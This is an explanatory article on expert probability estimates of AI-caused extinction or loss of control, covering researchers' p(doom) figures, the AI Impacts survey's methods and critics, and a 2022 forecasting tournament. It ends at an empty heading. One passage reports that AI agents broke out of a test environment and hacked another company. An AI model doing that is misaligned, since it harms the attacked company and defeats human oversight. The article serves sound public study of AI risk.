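# How likely is loss of control over AI? Expert estimates, their disagreement, and the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms

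## What the estimates are about and how far apart they lie

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, while others think the prospect is so remote that it hardly deserves discussion. Many of them have given probabilities, which range from effectively zero to near certainty. Such an estimate is informally called a p(doom), one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People often quote a p(doom) without giving a date or saying what they count as doom.

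These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Both companies build some of the most capable AI systems. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026), and the post drew more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

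The three made different claims. Coxon reported what colleagues think possible and gave no probability, while Marks included outcomes other than extinction. Only Hubinger gave a number with both an event and a deadline, and that number was about future systems. Hubinger called the current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Within three days, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) had attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

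Critics said that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor the leading firms. Anthropic was then weeks away from a planned sale of shares to the public. Coxon answered, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which addresses his own motives but not the companies'.

A further objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is the distraction argument that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. Present harms are those AI already causes or is starting to cause, such as biased decisions, harm to workers and market concentration. The dispute over probabilities matters here because the less likely a catastrophe is, the harder it is to justify any attention that existential risk takes from present harms.

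### Events, deadlines and conditions

"Doom" can refer to several different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

The first is loss of control, and small versions of it have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called recent incidents of this kind a "real-world preview" of losing control. They were only a preview because the companies could still pause training and investigate. The estimates concern a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

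Disempowerment means people survive but permanently lose the ability to steer what happens to them, while extinction means nobody survives. Both count as existential catastrophes. Loss of control could lead to either, or conceivably to neither if the systems that nobody can shut down do limited damage. Forecasting studies often also cover catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, and AI could contribute to one without any loss of control, for instance if a terrorist used it to design a pathogen.

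Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, separated the steps more clearly than most. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he wrote in a post that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He expects loss of control if that condition holds, but describes the deaths that might follow only as possible. The death of most people would far exceed the one-tenth threshold but fall short of extinction.

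How much difference can this make to a number? Take an imaginary forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody builds human-level AI by 2036, and a 90% chance by 2100. If somebody builds it, she gives a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of it. If they lose control, she gives a 50% chance that everyone dies. (For simplicity, suppose that the later events follow soon after the first and that AI can cause extinction in no other way.) The last two figures are conditional probabilities, the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Her answer now depends on the question:

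- Loss of control, if somebody builds human-level AI: 20%.
- Loss of control by 2100, with no "if": 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.
- Extinction by 2100: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9%.
- Extinction by 2036: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4%.

A journalist could report any of the four estimates as the expert's p(doom). The highest is five times the lowest, even though the expert's views have not changed.

Estimates vary with the outcome being estimated. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes a forecasting study in which specialists gave a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 12% chance of a catastrophe. According to the list, the people on it also use different definitions and often give no time horizon.

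The same estimate is sometimes reported for different events. The best-known case is that of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. In an interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave "10% to 20%" as the chance that AI systems "will take over". By October 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting the same 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. A takeover that leaves people alive would count towards only the first figure, so the two probabilities cannot be equal for anyone who thinks such a takeover is possible.

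### What kind of number this is

These estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is that something will happen. Someone who gives 10% is as confident of the event as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The estimates are not frequencies, like the share of smokers who get lung cancer, because there are no known past cases of AI destroying a civilisation to count. For everyday questions, we can check a person's probabilities by collecting many of her forecasts and seeing whether the things she rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. We can't check estimates of extinction this way, because it can happen at most once and would leave nobody to record the result.

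Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, concludes that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science". Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN in August 2026, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". His defence, as Constantin reports it, is that a rough guess can be enough to act on, since people told of a 10% chance that a bus will crash would not board it. That argument holds only if 10% is roughly right, and Huang would presumably say that the risk is negligible. But his objection also applies to low estimates, because if no scientific method can produce the 10% figure, a confident estimate of zero has no scientific basis either.

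Some people who give these figures treat them more as a report on the state of the argument than as a measurement. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. He adds in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he is not claiming precision and that the figure reflects how many of the most basic debates remain open. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can likewise use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who gives a round number may therefore have weighed the question carefully, or may have little idea and be unable to rule the outcome out. These two kinds of estimate deserve different treatment, because a good new argument should change the second much more than the first.

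### Six people's estimates

The spread is plain even among a handful of prominent people. Hinton needs three rows.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", undefined | none | quoted September 2026 | own words, no number |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | none | 2025 | own words |
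| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | extinction | none of his own; the question concerned the next ten years | September 2026 | own words |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | none | October 2026 | quotation in a headline |
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026 | own words |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | none | September 2026 | reporter's paraphrase |
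| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none | October 2026 | own words |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none | reported September 2026 | reporter's paraphrase |

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rates the risk lowest but gives no figure. Scribner quotes him comparing it with nuclear war, while on PauseAI's list he compares it with an asteroid strike. The asteroid comparison is a much stronger statement, because astronomers can estimate that large asteroids strike very rarely, whereas nobody knows that the chance of nuclear war this century is small. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

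At the other end, the figure for Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, varies by outlet. Scribner gives 99.99%, while Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* gives 99.999999%. The first implies a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding doom, while the second implies a chance of one in a hundred million. Neither outlet quotes Yampolskiy giving the number, so they are better evidence that he thinks doom is almost certain than of his exact estimate.

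Hinton's estimates are the hardest to reconcile. On 9 September he told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In the same interview, according to 凤凰网, he said that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, and that the disaster he once thought 30 to 50 years off might now be ten years away or less. Six weeks later, the Spanish newspaper El País published an interview with him, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), whose headline quoted him as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". He may have changed his mind or been answering a different question, or the headline may have misquoted him. The BBC figure is better supported because it fits what he had told CNN a month earlier.

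The estimates near 10% are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said "at least" 10%, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible with Irving's 50%. Hinton was responding to the ten-year claim that Hubinger had just made public, although he had named similar figures before. Irving's estimate has no deadline, but that explains little of the gap between him and Hubinger. In an interview with Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving expected superintelligence within roughly two to three years, while allowing that it might take 10 to 20.

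Differences in the event or deadline being estimated can plausibly account for a factor of five, as with the imaginary forecaster, and perhaps rather more. They cannot explain the gap between LeCun, who considers the danger less likely than an asteroid strike, and Yampolskiy, who considers it nearly certain, so part of the disagreement must be about how dangerous AI is. Hinton once said that nearly all experts could agree on a probability above 1% and below 99%. Yampolskiy's figure is above that range, and LeCun's asteroid comparison puts him below it.

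With a spread this wide, the choice of average matters. The median is the middle answer when all are listed in order, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. If we count LeCun as 0%, use Hinton's September figure and treat the two floors as exact, the six answers are 0, 10, 10, 10, 50 and 99.99, with a median of 10% and a mean of 30%. Without Yampolskiy, the mean falls to 16% and the median stays at 10%. These averages only illustrate the arithmetic, since the answers are about different events and can't be combined into one estimate. When a few people give very high answers, the mean will be well above the typical answer.

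Newspapers call all six people experts, but on this subject the word covers several kinds of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers, such as LeCun and Hinton, design and study AI systems. AI safety researchers, including Hubinger, Nanda, Irving and Yampolskiy, study how those systems might go wrong and how to prevent it. Forecasters specialise in estimating probabilities. The best of them, called superforecasters, are generalists who have a record of answering short-term questions accurately, though many know little about the technology. Policy specialists study how governments and companies behave, which affects whether anyone would stop a dangerous project in time.

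None of these groups has a record of predicting extinctions, and selection affects who joins each one. That effect is probably strongest in safety research, since people who think a danger is imaginary seldom spend a career on it. Four of the six people in the table come from that field, and none of the six is a forecaster or a policy specialist. All six also chose to speak in public. Wider groups tend to give lower estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Superforecasters have generally given even lower estimates.

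## Surveys of AI researchers

The typical answer of 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts sends to people who publish AI research. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the best known. After Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted its results in January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question was broader than that, and most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond.

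### From 20,000 invitations to one number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, five of them conferences and one a journal. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of the emails they sent, 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

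Grace's team wanted replies from more than just people already worried about AI, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants could also claim $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a survey that took most people about 15 minutes. The team had first tested payment by offering it to one small group but not another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and then sent at least four reminders.

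To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only some respondents, chosen at random. They also tested wording by giving random groups slightly different versions of a question. The groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long run. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions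 differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Event | Cause named | Deadline | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effect on humanity | high-level machine intelligence, which respondents assume will exist | none | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
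| Extinction or severe disempowerment | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues in one place describe the last three shares as people who answered *above* 10%. That can't be right for the third row, because if 51% had gone above 10%, the median would have done so too.)

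Only the third row is about loss of control, and its median is twice that of the row above. No one could consistently hold both views, because losing control is only one way AI advances might end in catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents may have given the higher estimate because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to picture. Some may also have thought they were being asked what would happen *if* people were unable to control AI.

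The gap is smaller than it looks because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group gives 10% or more. In the two groups, 47% and 51% did so, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The 2022 wave showed the same medians, 5% and 10%, though only about 150 people answered each version. This evidence suggests that respondents saw loss of control as a large part of the danger, but the survey can't show how large.

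The means are harder to reconcile. For the question in the second row, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, although it should have been higher because that question covers more kinds of disaster and assumes that the most powerful AI will exist. The most likely reason for the lower mean is the question's format. Respondents had to divide probability among five outcomes, so giving a large share to the worst left less for the other four, while the direct question imposed no such limit.

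In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks stem "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace's team also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one, that the systems would "take actions to attain power", which is central to a prominent argument for expecting a catastrophe. So a researcher can think that much of the public alarm is confused, doubt one of the main steps in the argument for it, and still give catastrophe at least a few per cent chance.

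The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both fell even though respondents expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, with the date by which they gave it a 50% chance moving from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but that probably doesn't explain the lower risk estimates, since the 2023 respondents from those two venues answered much like the rest.

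### The researchers who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. It could be large here because 85% of the researchers did not respond, even if that is normal for a survey of this kind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defends the response rate as normal or better, since past experience suggests about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

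Self-selected groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people at a public event at Harvard answered a version of the extinction question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The paper lists the audience's self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference, though the question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

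In 2023, 58% of those who answered the general question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone the team reached. Their answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, however the non-respondents would have answered. Grace says that refuting this claim was one reason for running the survey. To say anything about the *typical* researcher, we need grounds for thinking that the majority who didn't respond hold similar views.

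AI Impacts offers several reasons to doubt that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation was vague, so they could not easily have chosen the survey for its subject. It did name some of the organisers and link to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would cover risk. Few people left once they saw the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing, and they could have seen at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end.

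Grace's team also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Women, industry researchers and heavily cited researchers were less likely to have replied. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. People who had studied in Asia were slightly under-represented and gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate. These comparisons are somewhat reassuring, but they cannot show whether people who replied held different opinions from people of the same sex, region and seniority who didn't reply.

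Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) that he read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective. If many researchers declined for the same reason, the survey would be missing the people most likely to give low estimates.

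Grace roughly guesses that a tenth of the non-respondents refused because of their views, though she thinks this is probably too high. If all of that tenth would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 53% and the median would not change. The median would fall below 5% only if about one non-respondent in six had refused for such reasons.

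There is almost no evidence on the true proportion. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who did not want to take part to say why, and twelve replied. Two said, among other things, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". That is one in six, right at the threshold, but twelve volunteers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

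The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". It then looked at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so committed campaigners can't be producing that median.

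This result answers one criticism of the survey but raises another. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% has little to do with their expertise. It may be the number an educated person writes down when an outcome seems unlikely but not absurd, which would make it closer to Irving's admission of open questions than to a worked-out estimate. Dietterich suspects this too, and doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis". People who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Thinking about the danger may make it look more serious, or people who already take it seriously may think about it more, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

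Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, points out that the six venues from which the team drew its invitees do not include the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness, whose authors study the technology's effects on society. Grace can reply that going from two venues to six hardly changed the answers, but the four additions were all general AI venues, so this reveals little about how ethics researchers would have answered. Mitchell was invited but ignored the email, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior people who get less email. The citation figures partly support her, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

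### Whether the questions led people to an answer

Dietterich also objected to questions that require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

The assumption that such machines will exist affects the headline figure less than this suggests. It is part of the general question about long-run effects, but not of the three direct questions about extinction. Respondents who thought the technology impossible could have answered zero to those three, yet the median answers were the same as for the general question or higher.

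A subtler worry is that asking about extinction makes it seem a real possibility. Grace points out that half the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That makes the questionnaire more balanced than its critics imply, but it does not show how people would have answered if the format had prompted them differently. In an experiment with members of the public, giving examples of rare events cut estimates of the risk by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that anything comparable happened here, because someone whose real estimate was one in a million would presumably have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. Her argument is persuasive for people who already had a tiny number in mind, but less so for those who had no number in mind until they were asked for a percentage.

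Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. One of the question's three versions does name a mechanism, human inability to control AI, and it drew the highest median estimate. But it doesn't describe how people would lose control or how that would kill or disempower them. An answer of 10% doesn't show which scenario the respondent had in mind, if any, so readers can't check the reasoning. Van Erven's complaint is therefore a valid objection to treating the answers as a risk assessment, but not to asking the question.

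Critics have also questioned the funding, which Grace and colleagues say came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money pays respondents to reduce bias. She has also written a well-known set of arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

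Outsiders can check part of this because the questions and anonymised answers are public. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the data, which used code that anyone can reuse. Outsiders could use the data to detect a manipulated result, but not to tell whether a team with other interests would have chosen other questions.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

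The newspapers reported "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as "wiping out humanity", which is a different event, as with Hinton's figures. The respondents gave a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, so their probability of extinction alone can be no higher than that figure and may be much lower.

AI Impacts lists the question's broad wording among the survey's real weaknesses. Grace's team chose it to cover every scenario that would effectively end humanity's future, whether or not anyone survived. Grace concedes that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" is misleading. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about everyone dying. She therefore suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the 5%.

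"Disempowerment" is itself vague. One respondent might picture machines that overrule every human government, while another might include a world in which people have comfortably handed all important decisions to AI, and the survey gives no way to separate these answers. The merged question is about right for estimating existential catastrophe, but its results can't be compared directly with Hubinger's or Irving's number, since they were both talking about deaths.

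### Dates that change with the wording

The answers about timing pose a harder problem for the survey. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the combined forecasts put the 50% date at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

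The form of the question also affected the answers. A random half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team removed impossible answers from around 200 respondents, who had given an event a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one.

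Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the 70-year gap, and that such large effects of wording suggest that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good. This is true when the errors cancel out, but not when the wording pushes everyone the same way. If the phrasing makes the estimates 17 years too late, surveying more people will not correct the error.

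The extinction figures look more stable than the dates, since they differed by a factor of two at most between versions of the question, while the dates differed by 70 years. But the extinction questions were also much more alike than the questions about dates, because they all described the outcome in the same way and asked for a percentage. The comparison of means suggests that a bigger change of format, asking respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, lowered the average by nearly half.

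The dates also affect answers to the version with a 100-year limit. A respondent who thought in terms of tasks might expect the dangerous technology within a few decades, leaving most of a century for things to go wrong. One who thought in terms of occupations might expect it in about 93 years, near the end of the period. The two could give very different estimates even if they agreed on how dangerous such machines would be.

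### Other surveys of researchers

Two other surveys of similar populations got answers that seem quite different. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that, when offered the same five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median respondent gave 2% to an extremely bad one and 20% to an extremely good one. The median for an extremely bad effect was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Because so many people answer with 1, 2, 5 or 10%, the lower 2019 figure could reflect a modest shift in opinion or a slightly different group of volunteers just as easily as a real dip in concern.

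In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The survey targeted a population of 6,323, so its response rate was about 5%, a third of the rate AI Impacts achieved a year later.

The two surveys asked about different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though a majority of one group dismissed the danger and a majority of the other gave it a chance of 5% or more. A nuclear war could leave many survivors, so a catastrophe on that scale is less extreme than extinction, and that question also set a deadline of 2100. More importantly, "plausible" has no agreed value as a probability, so somebody who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably answer either way.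 In both surveys, a large minority of the field takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and few people regard it as the expected outcome. A 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors fits the same pattern. On where we will "land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% were extremely pessimistic.

### What researchers think now

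All of these figures are old by the standards of the field. The 2023 respondents answered in October of that year, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and nobody had seen an AI agent break out of a test environment and attack another company. Their 5% reflects opinion at that time, and their views may have moved in either direction since. Between 2022 and 2023, the average estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome fell even as AI progressed rapidly.

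The 2024 wave would provide an update, but its results appear to be unpublished. In the FAQ of 31 October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon". A list of posts on the AI Impacts blog, with that FAQ as its newest entry, includes no results from the 2024 wave. If published now, the results would be about two years old.

In a newer survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The result is difficult to interpret because the original document is hard to find, and it is unclear who ran the survey, whom they invited, how many replied and exactly what the question said. Each of these details made a visible difference in the surveys whose methods are public.

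The closest comparison is a 2023 question about which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In that survey, 35% chose a slower rate, 39% a faster one, and 27% the current one. The rise from 35% to more than half would mark a considerable change of mood if the two samples were comparable, but they may not be. Support for a slowdown is also a view about policy. A researcher could want one because of job losses or misuse, or because even a small chance of catastrophe seems unacceptable, without having raised her estimate of that chance.

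## Forecasting tournaments and the measurement of small probabilities

Researchers lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly. Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, give them months instead of minutes, and ask them to write down their reasons. Paying for accuracy is easy on ordinary questions, because the organisers can wait for the outcome and compute a penalty. The penalty is commonly the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that then happens gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

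The method fails for extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Few people will work hard now for a prize due in 2100, and the prize can't be paid if humanity is extinct. The penalty also barely differs between small probabilities. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty of 0.000001 and a forecast of 3% receives 0.0009. The second forecast is thirty times the first, but a single unlucky answer about next year's oil price would outweigh the difference in penalties.

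Reciprocal scoring is one way round the delay. Each participant gives her own probability and also predicts what other participants will answer. The organisers can pay for good predictions as soon as the tournament closes, because they already have those answers. The idea is that if the others are trying hard to find the truth, a participant can best predict their answers by working out the truth as well as she can. People who predict others' answers well tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to questions about the distant future.

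The method's weakness is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the consensus, which can be wrong. Suppose an engineer has good private reasons to put a risk at 20% but expects the typical answer to be 3%. She gets the largest reward by predicting 3%. The method still records her own estimate of 20%, but she gets no reward for it even if she is right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Prizes also went to people who wrote persuasive reasons. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped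 that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

They ended up far apart. In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity.

| Event | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
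| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times theirs for 2100. PauseAI lists both the 3% and the 12%, and labels the 3% as the chance of an existential catastrophe. The question was narrower than that, because it excluded outcomes in which AI takes over but leaves people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader range of outcomes in a follow-up with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

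Estimates also varied enormously within each group, which the medians do not show. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile estimate was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Different expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive explain part of the gap between the groups. In a later survey, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, which rose to 1% if human-level AI or something similarly transformative exists by 2070. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, so timing cannot explain the whole gap.

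The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. It also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI is probably a more general disagreement about how fragile the world is.

The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, against 0.38% for the whole group. Their success may not reflect better judgment about risk, because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so anyone who also gave a low estimate would predict the majority well without any special skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues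 (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is consistent with this explanation.

The superforecasters took AI risk seriously even though they gave it a low probability. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question after the tournament about how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

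### Why the debate changed so few minds

After four months, Karger and colleagues write, "neither side materially moved the other's views". They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed each new piece of evidence on its merits, since the views of people who share evidence should then converge. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. People who make very low forecasts for 2100 are equally free of that risk, so this explanation doesn't favour either side.

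A livelier tournament format might also have changed more minds. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants describe a tiring exercise. They argued in writing with a dozen or so mostly anonymous users, and one recalls often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded. Another thought the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, when a few central disagreements about AI deserved most of the time. By one commenter's account, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

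The experts were not typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. As with the survey of AI researchers, people who already took these risks seriously were probably more willing to spend months discussing them. The 3% figure therefore comes from a few dozen AI experts who chose to take part, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given a different one.

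### How the short-range forecasts turned out

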